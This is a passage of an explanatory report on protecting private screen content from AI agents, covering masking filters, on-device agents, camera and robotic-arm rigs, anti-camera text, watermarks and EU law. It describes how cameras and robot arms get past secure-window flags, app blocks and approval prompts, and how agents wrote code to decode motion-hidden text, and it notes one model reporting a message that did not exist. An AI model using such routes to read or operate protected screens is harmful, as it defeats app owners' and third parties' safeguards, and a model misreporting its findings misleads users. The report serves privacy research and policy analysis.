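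The longer a task runs, the more likely a filter is to miss a private detail or cover a button the agent needs. In the screenshots that Cen and colleagues prepared, an average task contained about nine private details across 11 screens. Suppose a filter catches each detail 95% of the time and wrongly covers a necessary button on 1% of screens. If the errors are independent, the filter would miss at least one detail in 37% of such tasks and cover a necessary button in about 10%.

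A stricter filter exposes less private information but interferes more with the agent's work. Blacking out every screen, for example, would expose nothing but leave the agent unable to complete any tasks. To judge a filter, we therefore need to know both the share of private items it exposes and the share of tasks the agent completes.

### The 28-task test

*CAPED* reports both numbers for 28 tasks. Nine used mock apps for shopping, messaging and health, ten used simple file, gallery and text-message apps, and nine used Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. The researchers planted private facts around each task. In the text-message app, for example, the other conversations had previews about cancer treatment, therapy, immigration and divorce.

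A planted fact counted as leaked if GPT-5.4, the judge, could find it in the screenshots sent to the agent's model. Facts that the task required did not count. The researchers averaged leakage only over completed tasks, so a filter would get no credit for stopping the agent before it reached anything private.

| Filter | Planted facts exposed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24 of 28 |
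| Replaces names and similar text only | 76% | 24 of 28 |
| Full filter | 29% | 25 of 28 |
| Full filter without the checks that uncover needed items | 14% | 21 of 28 |
| Full filter without the analysis of the task | 3% | 9 of 28 |

The researchers' main measure weights a fact about health, money or legal trouble three times as heavily as a name. The improvement on this measure is almost the same, with the score falling from 0.766 with no filter to 0.268 with the full filter.

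Replacing text did almost nothing to prevent leaks. In one task, the agent had to find sunglasses in the mock shop, where the page also recommended maternity clothes and baby products. Removing the customer's name from that page does not hide that the customer is probably pregnant. The filter without task analysis leaked very little, mostly because it stopped the agent from working. In the sunglasses task, it covered the shop's icon on the home screen, so the agent could not open the app.

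The full filter did less well in the real Google apps, where the weighted leakage score fell only from 0.433 to 0.347 and the agent completed seven of the nine tasks instead of eight. In one task, the filter covered the thumbnails that the agent needed to find a receipt in a photo album. I would give the results from these apps more weight than the average because they are the closest to what people use, although nine tasks are very few.

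Open-ended requests were the largest source of the remaining leaks. The weighted score was 0.614 for completed tasks of this kind and 0.191 for the others.

### The cost on ordinary tasks

The researchers also tested the filter on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks with no planted secrets. GUI-Owl-7B, a small open model, completed 77 tasks (66%) without the filter and 64 (55%) with it. With the filter, the model failed 19 tasks it had previously completed and completed six it had previously failed.

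Of the 19 failures, the researchers attributed six mainly to faults in the test setup or the apps. Another six were recoverable when they reran the tasks under different conditions. They attributed the remaining seven to the filter. It sometimes hid a control, but more often it changed the picture enough to send the agent down a different path, or the agent ran out of permitted steps before it could recover.

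The filter shows unfamiliar screens in full, and it did not recognise the app or page in 45% of the steps it logged on AndroidWorld. If a user keeps a diary in an app from a small developer, the filter might send every entry to the server. Covering unfamiliar screens by default would be safer, but the agent would then presumably complete fewer than 64 tasks.

### Can a model find what is private?

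In a messaging app, *CAPED* covers all text first, so it doesn't have to recognise which messages are private. A filter that covers only private items must find each one. *GUIGuard-Bench*, which first appeared in January 2026, tested how well eight models could find private items in 4,080 screenshots from 241 tasks on Android phones and Linux computers. Human annotators had marked the private items.

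| What the model had to do | Android | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89% | 63% |
| Find each private item | 53% | 14% |
| Find the item and correctly label its risk, its category and whether the task needed it | 9% | 0.6% |

The models could usually tell that something on a phone screen was private, but they missed nearly half of the private items. They did far worse on computer screens, which hold more text and often show several private items at once.

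These figures probably understate how well the models would work as filters. An item counted as detected only if the model output nearly all of the item's text and drew a box that closely matched the annotators' box. A larger box could hide the item completely and still count as a miss. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are presumably better. But a filter on a phone has to use a small model, and most of the tested models were large.

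The right answer isn't always clear, either. When ten annotators independently labelled the same tasks, their agreement was only 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

### Black boxes, mosaics and invented names

The researchers then compared four ways of hiding an item once it has been found. They replayed the recorded tasks to seven models, with and without masking, and had GPT-5 score how closely the resulting plans matched, from 0 (different goals or actions) to 4 (the same action, target and intent). They considered 3 acceptable. In a separate test, they checked whether two models could recover private items from the masked screenshots.

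| Method | Average planning score | Private items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Black box over the item | 1.97 | 2–7% |
| Mosaic (coarse blurring) | 2.06 | 2–6% |
| Random squares over parts of the item | 2.11 | 12–13% |
| Invented text of the same kind and length | 1.79 | 13–19% |

The planning scores suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 2.83 across all methods, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating screens, scored 0.55. The planning score does not measure task success, because a changed plan might work just as well.

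Masks also made the agents' clicks less accurate. On 970 Android screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Pro clicked the correct target 98% of the time without masks and 78% of the time with black boxes.

Text covered by a black box is unreadable, so the 2–7% that the models recovered came from items the annotators had overlooked. This is roughly the leakage to expect from careful human labelling, and an automatic filter would probably miss more.

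The mosaic did about as well in this test, but a black box is safer for a login code because a mosaic keeps the average colours of what it covers. Someone who knew the font and that the item was a six-digit login code could make mosaics of possible codes and look for a match. The test did not include this attack.

Replacing private text with invented text ranked last on both measures. A language model swapped each private item for another of the same type, so "Lee" might become "Kim". If the user asks for the conversation with Lee, the agent looks for a name that is no longer on the screen, which may explain the poor planning score.

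### Placeholders and structured text

*CAPED* avoids the problem with invented names by using consistent placeholders. PERSON_1 stands for Bob in both the instruction and the screenshots, so the agent can still connect them.

But if the agent has to type Bob's name into a search box, software on the phone must replace the placeholder with the real name. The paper describes an earlier design that does this, much as Chrome's password manager fills in a password without giving it to Gemini. Placeholders cover only text, so Bob's photograph needs a separate mask.

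Instead of a screenshot, a device could send only a list of the text and buttons on the screen, taken from the interface description that screen readers use, so photographs would stay on the device. The filter would receive each item separately and would not have to find it in an image, a step that took up most of CAPED's processing time.

To read a structured description of the screen instead of a screenshot, the agent would usually need the accessibility access that Android has been restricting. Screenshots also work in almost any app, as Cen and colleagues point out, whereas structured descriptions depend on what the app supplies. The text itself is often private, so the filter would still have to identify which names and messages to remove. *GUIGuard-Bench* leaves this approach for future work.

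### Which screens reveal the most

Models read some parts of a screen much more easily than others. In a September 2026 study, Cen and colleagues found that models did best with standard layouts such as profile pages, contact lists and labelled app icons. They had more trouble with status-bar symbols, gallery thumbnails, advertisements and profile pictures.

When GPT-5-mini built a profile from a whole task, it got 83% of explicit identifying details right, but only 59% of those it had to infer. Card details and income were among the easier details to get right, at 82% to 88%. Most models got fewer than half of the users' habits and preferences right.

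The researchers tested three filters that blurred private areas of the screen. The coarse filter did this without dividing the screen into elements. The second blurred individual elements, and the third did the same but left visible whatever the task needed. The researchers measured how many planted details GPT-5-mini could still identify and how often four agents chose the correct next action.

| Filter | Details GPT-5-mini identified | Fall in agents' correct actions |
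|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | None |
| Coarse | 69% | 27–34% |
| Element by element | 54% | 15–20% |
| Element by element, sparing what the task needs | 57% | 6–10% |

(The paper gives GPT-5-mini's unfiltered rate as 82.5% in this experiment and 74.7% in its main results, and does not explain the difference.)

Filtering element by element worked better than coarse blurring in both respects. Also leaving visible what the task needed roughly halved the agents' losses and exposed only slightly more information. GPT-5-mini still identified more than half of the details under every filter. These percentages include details that the task required, so they can't be compared with CAPED's leakage rates. The last column measures individual actions, and one wrong action can ruin a task, so the loss in completed tasks could be larger.

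The paper's summary makes the trade-off look better than it was. It pairs a reduction in profiling of up to 58% with a performance loss of about 8%, but those figures come from different filters. The 58% is the best result for any model under the second filter, which reduced the agents' correct actions by 15% to 20%. The filter with the 8% loss reduced profiling by 31% to 47%, depending on the model.

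### What layout and context give away

Even a perfectly masked message list shows that the user has many conversations, which app they use and roughly how long each preview is. Invented text of the same length still reveals the original's length. If the screenshot includes the status bar, it also shows the time. A placeholder that appears at the top of the list every day probably stands for someone close to the user, even if the remote model never receives the name.

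*GUIGuard-Bench* suggests that the best models planned well despite the masks because they could infer the purpose and structure of the covered areas. The same ability would presumably help someone build a profile of the user.

*CAPED* filters each screenshot separately and keeps no record of what earlier ones revealed, so clues can also build up over time. A shopping page, a calendar entry and a map might each pass the filter but together point to a medical condition. When Cen and colleagues combined tasks from several apps for the same invented user, the profiles became more complete with each app they added.

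Users cannot easily judge this by looking. In a small study, the same researchers showed 16 people screenshots from agents' tasks. Thirteen rated the unmasked versions as high-risk, and five said the same of the masked ones. But when participants thought a detail was safe or were unsure, the models had inferred it correctly 32% of the time. The gap was widest for details like occupation and interests, which rarely appear explicitly on the screen.

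### Trusting the filter

A masking filter reads the user's instruction and every unmasked screen, so it has at least as much access as the agent it is supposed to restrict. *CAPED* assumes that the phone and the filter are trustworthy and that the remote model does its job properly, although the company running the model may keep or study what it receives. The design does not address malicious apps, a compromised operating system or prompt injection.

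If the agent's developer also supplies the filter, the user still has to trust that company to mask the right things. A filter from the phone's maker or an independent developer would split that trust between two parties, but someone would have to update it as apps and agents change.

Companies may be tempted to weaken the arrangement because the filters are slow. CAPED's filter added about 2.3 seconds to each step and nearly six seconds at the start of a task, and the researchers ran it on a computer, with a separate service for the heavier models. Cen and colleagues' filter took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a powerful desktop graphics card, or nearly four minutes for an average task. A company could make either filter faster by moving it to the cloud, but the unmasked screenshots would then go to a server, which the filter is meant to prevent.

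Masking is also of little use to an app developer who does not want the screen read at all. Signal, for example, cannot know whether an agent uses a filter or how good the filter is. If Signal blocks screenshots, the filter gets a blank window, like any other program. Masking mainly protects a user who has already decided to let an agent work on the screen, and that user's contacts.

### Running the whole agent on the device

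If the agent's model runs on the phone, the screenshots can stay there, and nobody has to decide which parts to hide from a server. The main drawback is that small models complete fewer tasks. Cen and colleagues compiled a table of published AndroidWorld results in which GUI-Owl-7B completed 66% of tasks and the best system, which used larger models from OpenAI and Google, completed 84.5%. These results mostly date from 2025, so both small and large models have probably improved since.

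Even a small model is hard to run on a phone. *CAPED* notes that the published instructions for running GUI-Owl-7B assume server hardware. Cen and colleagues' filter uses a model of about the same size, with 8 billion parameters, which took up 17 GB of graphics memory. Compression could reduce this to about 8 GB, but that is all the memory many phones have. A phone that could run this filter quickly could probably run a small agent instead.

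The AndroidWorld result supports the same point. GUI-Owl-7B served as the remote model and completed 64 tasks from masked screenshots. On a device able to run it, the same model could have used the unmasked screenshots and completed 77 tasks without sending any screenshots to a server. Masking makes sense only if the remote model performs better with masked screenshots than a local model does with unmasked ones.

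The work can also be split between two models, a design that *GUIGuard-Bench* considers practical. A remote model plans from masked screenshots, and a local model finds the right place to tap. For example, the remote model might decide to open PERSON_1's chat, and the local model, which sees the full screen, would find Bob's row. Masking a button by mistake would then do less harm, as long as the remote model could work out that the button was there.

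An agent that runs on the phone can still paste part of an email into a hotel's booking form or save the messages it reads.

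## Cameras pointed at the screen

An agent can also read a display without running on the device, by using a camera pointed at the screen. IOActive notes that a phone camera gets past both the window-exclusion flag and hardware DRM. Those protections control which software receives a copy of the picture, but the panel must still emit the picture as unprotected light for the user to see it.

Text recognition and vision models can now turn photographs of a screen into text. Someone who photographs a colleague's monitor every minute could therefore search the pictures much as Recall's users search their snapshots. Such photographs used to be of limited use because somebody had to look through them, and there would be hundreds from a single day.

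Reading a screen does not require a special camera. *A Multi-Modal Robotic Framework for Physical GUI Interaction Testing* (Freitas, 2026) tested five Android apps using a 4K webcam pointed at a phone in natural light. The software read more than 95% of the text correctly, though glare remained a problem. If each character had an independent 95% chance of being read correctly, one photograph would yield all six digits of a login code about 74% of the time. A second or third photograph would usually supply any missing digits, unless a reflection covered the same digit each time.

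### Phone agents with a camera and an arm

Fu, Tian and Bian (2024), in *PeriGuru*, built an agent that reads a phone through a camera and operates it with a robotic arm. They designed it for people who find apps difficult, such as older people and those with poor eyesight, and wanted it to work without any permission from the phone. It repeats five steps:

1. The camera photographs the phone, and software straightens the photograph into something like a screenshot.
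2. One program finds the icons, buttons and input fields, and a text-recognition service from Google or Baidu reads the words.
3. Other software groups the items into lists, labels common icons (a magnifying glass becomes "search") and writes a description of the screen that resembles the code of a web page.
4. A language model receives the task, the description and a record of earlier actions, and chooses the next action.
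5. The arm taps, swipes or types.

Screenshots are easier to collect than photographs of screens, so the researchers trained the step 2 program on screenshots they had tilted, distorted and unevenly lit. This raised its average detection score on real photographs by about 12%.

The agent was tested on 72 tasks in ten apps for news, social media, shopping and learning. Half the tasks took a single step and the rest averaged 3.5 steps. The baseline was AppAgent, an existing phone agent, run in a mode that lays a grid over the picture and prompts the model for coordinates.

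| Agent | Single-step tasks completed | Longer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AppAgent with a grid | 14 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| PeriGuru, model receives picture and description | 30 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| PeriGuru, model receives description only | 31 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

PeriGuru completed 82% of the tasks with the picture, 2.3 times AppAgent's rate. AppAgent planned 42 tasks correctly, but the arm tapped the wrong place in 16 of them. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so a similar setup would presumably do better today.

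Fu and colleagues argue that a camera protects privacy better than an assistant installed on the phone, because the user does not have to give software control of the device. The camera cannot open stored files by itself, but it photographs everything on the display, including a banking window that Android would blank in a screenshot. Even when the language model receives only the description, the text-recognition service receives the picture.

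A robotic arm alone does not let an agent bypass screen-capture controls. *See-Control* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also used an arm to tap the phone, but its agent viewed the screen through mirroring. Android's secure-window flag should therefore blank a protected window for this agent, as it does when a user casts the phone to an ordinary television. The agent completed 63 of 155 tasks, including two of the 15 that involved several apps.

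The arm gets around controls on who can press a button. Doubao needed a special Android permission to simulate touches, and an app can refuse Doubao through SAEP. The arm's stylus physically touches the glass, so the phone receives no request it could refuse. Even Android Protected Confirmation, which blocks software from pressing its approval button, would probably accept a press from a robot. Zhao and colleagues list approving two-factor prompts among the jobs a home robot will need to do, and 20 of the 25 people they surveyed expected home robots to be able to operate a phone.

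Software testers have used similar rigs for years. *NiCro* (2023) describes one with a high-resolution camera and an arm that holds a stylus. Sellers now offer them for agents too. ClawHub's *FlexArm Robot Arm* listing describes a kit that gives an agent camera images, text recognition and a mechanical finger. One of the listing's sample requests is to open WeChat, which has blocked Doubao.

Someone has to put the phone in front of the rig and unlock it. This rules out remote attackers, but not a user who wants help with an app whose developer has blocked agents.

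### Smart glasses and live video

Smart glasses and phone assistants can read a screen without a camera rig. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses let the wearer ask an AI assistant about whatever is in front of them, and Gemini and ChatGPT can both take live video from a phone's camera. A user whose laptop blocks screenshots of Signal can point a phone at the screen and ask the assistant to summarise the chat, and Signal cannot detect this.

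Accidental capture may be more common. If someone wearing smart glasses asks about a recipe near an open laptop, the picture the glasses take may include an email on its screen. *ScreenAvoider* (2014) addressed the same problem in wearable cameras that take pictures all day, and proposed a filter on the camera's side. Its software recognises when a picture contains a screen, whatever the screen shows, so the device could hold that picture back. Such a filter would work only if the company that makes the glasses included it. It would also hinder a blind wearer who wants the glasses to read a screen aloud.

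### Privacy filters and onlooker detection

A privacy filter is a sheet over the display that makes it look dark from the side, typically beyond about 30 degrees to the left or right. If the user sits 60 centimetres from the screen, a passenger in the next seat, 60 centimetres to the side, views it from 45 degrees and sees a dark panel. Someone two metres behind the user and also 60 centimetres to the side views it from about 13 degrees and can read it.

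Filters therefore help on trains and in open-plan offices, but they do nothing against a camera mounted directly above a phone, or against a camera in the user's own glasses, which views the screen from nearly the same angle as the user's eyes.

Some business laptops use the webcam to look for a second face and then dim or blur the screen, and some exam-monitoring software looks for a raised phone. These systems can interrupt a person reading over the user's shoulder, but taking a photograph is much faster. Many cameras need a thirtieth of a second or less, so if the software checks the webcam ten times a second, someone may photograph the screen before it dims or blurs.

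The detector also has to recognize the observer from the webcam image. A robotic rig has no face, a camera on a shelf may be outside the webcam's view, and smart glasses on the user look like ordinary glasses. A more sensitive detector will blank the screen more often when a colleague walks past, and users may turn it off. The detector also keeps a camera running in front of users all day, which reduces their privacy.

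An organisation that controls a room can ban phones and cameras from it, as many secure government sites do. If people obey, the ban works against every kind of camera, whatever the screen displays. It doesn't help a bank whose customers check their accounts in cafés, or an examiner whose students sit the exam at home. Smart glasses make the ban harder to apply, because the wearer may need the lenses to see. A fair rule would have to offer that person ordinary glasses or an exception.

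### Flicker, patterns and short display times

Many screens control their brightness by switching pixels on and off very quickly. Most phone cameras read their sensor one row at a time, so some rows record the screen when it is bright and others when it is dark. The photograph then has stripes that people don't see on the screen. *RIFLE* (2025) explains that moiré, the wavy pattern familiar from photographs of monitors, comes instead from the display's pixel grid interfering with the grid on the camera's sensor.

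A display could exaggerate these effects to spoil photographs, but the photographer can often reduce the stripes by using a longer exposure. If a screen pulses 240 times a second, an exposure of a thousandth of a second catches about a quarter of one pulse, so the stripes are strong. An exposure of a thirtieth of a second covers eight full pulses, and the differences between rows mostly average out. *VDFP* (2026) reports that shorter exposures usually make the stripes worse.

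Software can also repair the picture. *VDFP* removes flicker from video, and *Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) presents a model that removes both stripes and moiré from photographs. The model was trained on pictures of many displays taken with different devices. It is meant for repairing ordinary photographs, but the same software would help someone read a screen designed to resist cameras. An AI model may be able to read the screen without this repair, since six large digits can stay legible in a badly distorted picture.

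IOActive suggests showing a secret only briefly and only after a tap. This also helps against occasional photographs, though IOActive reports no tests against a camera. If a wearable camera takes one picture every 30 seconds, a login code visible for two seconds has about a one-in-fifteen chance of being photographed, while a code visible for 30 seconds is almost certain to be photographed.

Showing the code only briefly does little to stop a camera that records video. At 30 frames a second, the camera captures 60 images of the code in two seconds, and the bank can't shorten the display much further without making the code hard for the customer to read. A robotic agent can also tap the button that reveals the code.

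### Text that appears only through motion

Another approach makes the text unreadable in any single frame. The screen fills with random black and white dots, and the dots inside the letters drift in the opposite direction from those outside. A pixel at position (*x*, *y*) and time *t* copies one sheet of random noise at (*x*, *y* + *vt*) if it is inside a letter, or a second sheet at (*x*, *y* − *vt*) if it is outside, where *v* is the speed. Both sheets are equally random, so a paused frame has no visible edge between letter and background. People see the letters when the dots move because human vision groups things that move together.

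*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to test AI models that accept video input. Its 451 clips hid words, objects and moving scenes in noise. Six people identified the contents 98% of the time. All 29 models in the revised results, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Telling the models to look for changes over time did not help, and neither did training two of them on 400 of the clips.

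The researchers say the models fail because they extract features from separate frames before connecting them, so when each frame is noise, there is nothing useful to connect. Popular Science compares this to looking at a flipbook one page at a time. People also fail when the frame rate is too low. Three participants got 95% right at 20 frames a second, 59% at ten, and none at one.

Models also have trouble with motion when there is no noise. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), the best of eight models recognised which way a camera was moving 24% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing and 98% for people.

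### Why combining frames recovers the text

The message is still in the video, because a person could not read it otherwise. A program can recover it by comparing two neighbouring frames, though not from a single frame. The comparison shows which way each patch of dots moved, and the border between the two directions traces the letters. More frames help to correct mistakes. Programs that measure motion this way are much older than today's AI models.

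Upadhyay and colleagues used such a program to draw the outlines onto the frames before giving them to the models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 56% on words and 83% on objects. It still scored only 4% on moving scenes, where the outlines came out broken. So these models could read the letters once ordinary software had turned the motion into a picture.

Newer agents can write that software themselves. In July 2026, Mixfont's *Ghost Font* offered a web page that turns a short message into a video of moving dots and adds a faint decoy message for AI models to find. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra both read the decoy in these videos and missed the real message until the maker told them which technique to look for. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 19 minutes on one example and then reported a message that did not exist.

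Other people soon reported that Fable and GPT-5.6 had read the moving text without a hint, by writing code to measure the motion. Some of these reports are doubtful, because the page's default message, "Ghost Font", is easy to confuse with its decoy, "Written in Ghost Font". But at least one user had typed their own message, and GPT-5.6 found it. Mixfont concedes that an agent able to run code can decode the dots. Developers have released stronger models since July, which presumably need even less help.

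Whether an agent can read the message therefore currently depends more on its tools than on its vision. An agent that takes one screenshot per step and cannot run code will probably see only noise, while one that can record a few seconds of video and run a program on it can probably read the message. A camera in the room can supply that video as easily as software on the device can.

Mixfont mentions an earlier attempt, the typeface ZXX. The designer Sang Mun released it in 2013 with noise and false marks meant to defeat text-recognition software, but ChatGPT now reads it from a single picture.

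Moving text is also unpleasant to use, and Mixfont's maker admits that its version is hard for people to read. Mixfont's page accepts at most 36 characters, which is enough for a login code but not for a conversation. Like protected video, moving text is a problem for blind customers, because their screen readers need ordinary text that an agent could read too.

### Watermarks that survive a photograph

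Microsoft suggests watermarks for its remote desktops. A watermark helps an investigator trace a leaked photograph of the screen to the session that was on display, but it does not stop anyone from reading the screen.

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) outlines an invisible version. Before sending an image, the system encodes the recipient's identity, the time and the session number in 64 to 128 bits, and adds them as a faint pattern:

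*marked image = original image + α × pattern*

A larger α makes the pattern stronger, so it is more likely to survive the camera but easier to see. The pattern should be moderately fine, because people would notice a very coarse one and the camera would blur away a very fine one. The paper describes the design but doesn't test it, and cites earlier work as evidence that marks can survive being captured from a screen by a camera.

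The evidence that watermarks survive being photographed from a screen is mixed. Designers train their watermarking systems on simulated photographs, with tilted views, uneven light and moiré. Yet *TIACam* (2026) photographed images on different monitors with different phones and found that three well-known systems deteriorated substantially. If the investigator's software reads each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it recovers a 64-bit mark perfectly only 53% of the time. The designer can add spare bits to correct errors, but the picture has to carry a longer mark.

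*NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that marks strong enough to survive a photograph visibly degrade the image. Its method instead leaves the image unchanged and derives a separate verification key from it. This may help an owner prove that a leaked image is theirs, but it cannot show which employee leaked a document, because every employee's screen displays the same pixels.

Leakers can also work together by combining copies from several screens, an attack that *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) warns most designs ignore. Only the marks differ from screen to screen, so combining the copies can weaken the marks and leave the document intact.

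Even a perfect mark identifies a session, not the person who held the camera. If someone photographed an employee's screen from behind, the employee would be the first suspect. A company should therefore treat the mark as a reason to investigate, not as proof of guilt.

AI agents make watermarks even less useful, because a model can read the photograph and pass on only the words. If the agent then deletes the photograph, the investigator has no watermark to examine.

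## European law on who may read the screen

Data-protection law applies to a copy of someone's message whether an agent made it by taking a screenshot, using an accessibility service or pointing a camera at the display. It can therefore cover cases that software settings cannot control. In the European Union, however, a competition law requires Google to let more AI assistants read the screens of Android phones.

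The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. Article 6(7) requires Google to give rivals free access to the Android functions that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a binding decision on how this requirement applies to AI assistants.

### What Google has to open

The decision covers 11 functions, according to the European Commission's explanation of it, *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Some have little to do with reading, such as waking an assistant by voice or running AI models on the phone. Six give an assistant information from the screen or other apps, or let it act in those apps.

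| Function | What the assistant gets | Whose agreement the Commission mentions | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Information about what the user is doing | The user's | No |
| Ambient data | A live stream from the screen, microphone, camera and speakers | The user's | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents and sensor data, for making unprompted suggestions | The user's | Yes |
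| Screen automation | The contents and controls of apps it operates in the background | The user's | Yes |
| Central access to app data | Data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | The user's and the app's | Yes |
| Structured integration | Tasks that apps choose to offer, such as sending a message | The user's and the app's | Yes |

Screen content is therefore included. The European Commission had already listed it in April, in the draft measures that accompany its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. With screen automation, an assistant can also read apps that the user is not looking at. In the Commission's example, the assistant opens a shopping list in a separate virtual window, reads the items and orders them in a supermarket's app.

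Users must be able to give explicit consent for each function. Google may not make a rival's settings more cumbersome than its own or reserve a function for the phone's default assistant.

The Commission mentions that apps have a choice only when it discusses stored data and structured tasks. Signal could therefore refuse to share its stored messages with assistants, which could still read them from the screen. But the decision entitles rivals only to the same access as Google's own services, so if Android blanks a secure window for Gemini, it can presumably blank it for a rival too. A new control that kept all assistants out of one app, as Signal wants, might also be lawful if it applied equally to Google's assistant.

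For five of the functions, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each applicant should get an answer within four weeks. The functions are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027, except for one voice feature that has another year.

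### The dispute over vetting

Phone makers currently help decide which assistants get deep access to a phone. Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard.

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, made the objection more specific in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They point out that the live stream from the screen is not among the five functions that can require certification, so Google would have to offer it to any app. They add that users must be able to bypass certification for those five, and that scammers could talk victims into doing so.

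The Commission's own list supports the first point. Oddly, Google may require certification of an assistant that suggests a restaurant based on the chat on the screen, but not of one that receives a live stream of the same screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman overstate their case when they call this access "hidden", because the Commission subjects it to the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google. Downloaded apps can already record the screen after the user accepts Android's dialog. The Commission does not mention a bypass in its explanation.

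Google's engineers also complain that outside bodies could certify an assistant without any oversight by Google. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that cites the decision's paragraphs, Google approves these bodies, can revoke a certificate, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

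The commentary objects that Google will judge its competitors by vague conditions, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is nearly the opposite of Google's complaint. In a 2025 decision, the Commission had refused to let Apple choose which rivals to trust, reasoning that outsiders cannot verify trust.

Twelve security specialists signed Google's post. Their worry about malicious apps is reasonable, though several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter vetting.

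The Commission's case rests mainly on competition. About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android phones, and Gemini has almost exclusive use of many of the functions. If Google keeps deciding who gets them, it decides who can compete with Gemini. On security, the Commission says Google may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, and that the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws continue to apply. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the April draft "a substantive and well-targeted intervention", which supports the competition argument more than the security one.

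Google announced an appeal on 29 September, saying the decision would weaken vital security protections on Android, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported that the case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep preparing to comply. The proceedings that produced the decision cannot lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission would have to open a separate case to penalise Google for ignoring the decision.

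Apple held Siri AI back from European iPhones. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) gives the DMA's access rules as the reason. The DMA has thus opened Android screens to more assistants but kept Siri AI from reading the screens of European iPhones.

### A friend's message

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on information about identifiable people. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

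Suppose Maya sends Tom a Signal message about her cancer treatment. Tom has turned off Signal's screenshot block, and the chat is open when he asks an assistant to find a restaurant. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to its provider's server. Tom agreed to this when he set up the assistant, but Maya did not and has no idea it happened.

Tom has probably not broken the GDPR, which does not apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In Ryneš (2014), it held that the exemption did not cover a man's home security camera because the camera also filmed the public street. Tom would also lose the exemption if he published Maya's message on an open website. If he were her doctor and used the assistant at work, his practice would be responsible for the data.

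It is less clear whether the exemption still covers someone who gives a cloud agent standing access to every chat on their phone. Tom's purpose is personal, but the agent regularly passes other people's messages to a company.

The assistant's provider cannot use Tom's exemption. The GDPR's preamble says the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing.

### Who is responsible for the screenshot

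Under the GDPR, the main responsibility falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. If the provider decides to keep screenshots for its own purposes or to train models on them, it is a controller for those uses, though it might argue that it is only a processor when it handles a screenshot for Tom. Many arrangements will fall between these cases, and a contract that calls the provider a processor is not decisive.

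As a controller, the provider needs a legal basis for using Maya's data, and Tom cannot consent for her. It would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against Maya's interests and what she could reasonably expect. Someone who writes to a friend on an encrypted app does not normally expect an AI company to receive the message. Because the message concerns her health, the provider must also meet an exception from a short list, such as her explicit consent. None of these exceptions seems likely to cover a restaurant search.

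Several other duties apply even if the provider finds a legal basis:

- **Purpose limits.** The provider collected the screenshot to find a restaurant. It may not later use Maya's message for an incompatible purpose, such as building an advertising profile of her.
- **Data minimization.** It may use only the data that the task requires. A picture of the whole display usually contains more, so the provider should be able to explain why it did not capture one app or mask the rest.
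- **Security.** It must protect the data in proportion to the risk. For an agent, this presumably includes protection against malicious instructions that make it send a screenshot to an attacker.
- **Notice.** A company that gets personal data from someone else must normally tell the person within a month. There is an exception if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the provider would probably rely on it because it has no reliable way to contact Maya.

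The GDPR does not prescribe a method for keeping restricted on-screen content from AI agents, so a regulator could not require a particular masking filter. However, a cheap and effective filter would make it harder for a provider to justify sending full screenshots.

Maya has a settled legal right to ask the provider for a copy of her data or demand its deletion. To use that right, she would have to know that Tom uses an assistant and which company runs it, and she depends largely on Tom to tell her. The company would then have to find her message among screenshots stored under Tom's account.

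If an assistant runs entirely on Tom's phone and the provider never receives the screenshot, the provider may not be a controller or a processor, and Tom's exemption may still apply. Nobody would then owe Maya any duties under the GDPR, but she would also have much less to fear, since her message would stay on a phone that already held it.

The DMA does not change these duties. When Tom gives a rival assistant access to his screen, his consent lets the assistant use the Android function but gives the provider no legal basis for using Maya's message. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. These were still a draft in July.

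### Meta's Muse and the British regulator

Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. Muse is available as an app and as a WhatsApp chat, and can send emails or buy things with the user's permission, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*.

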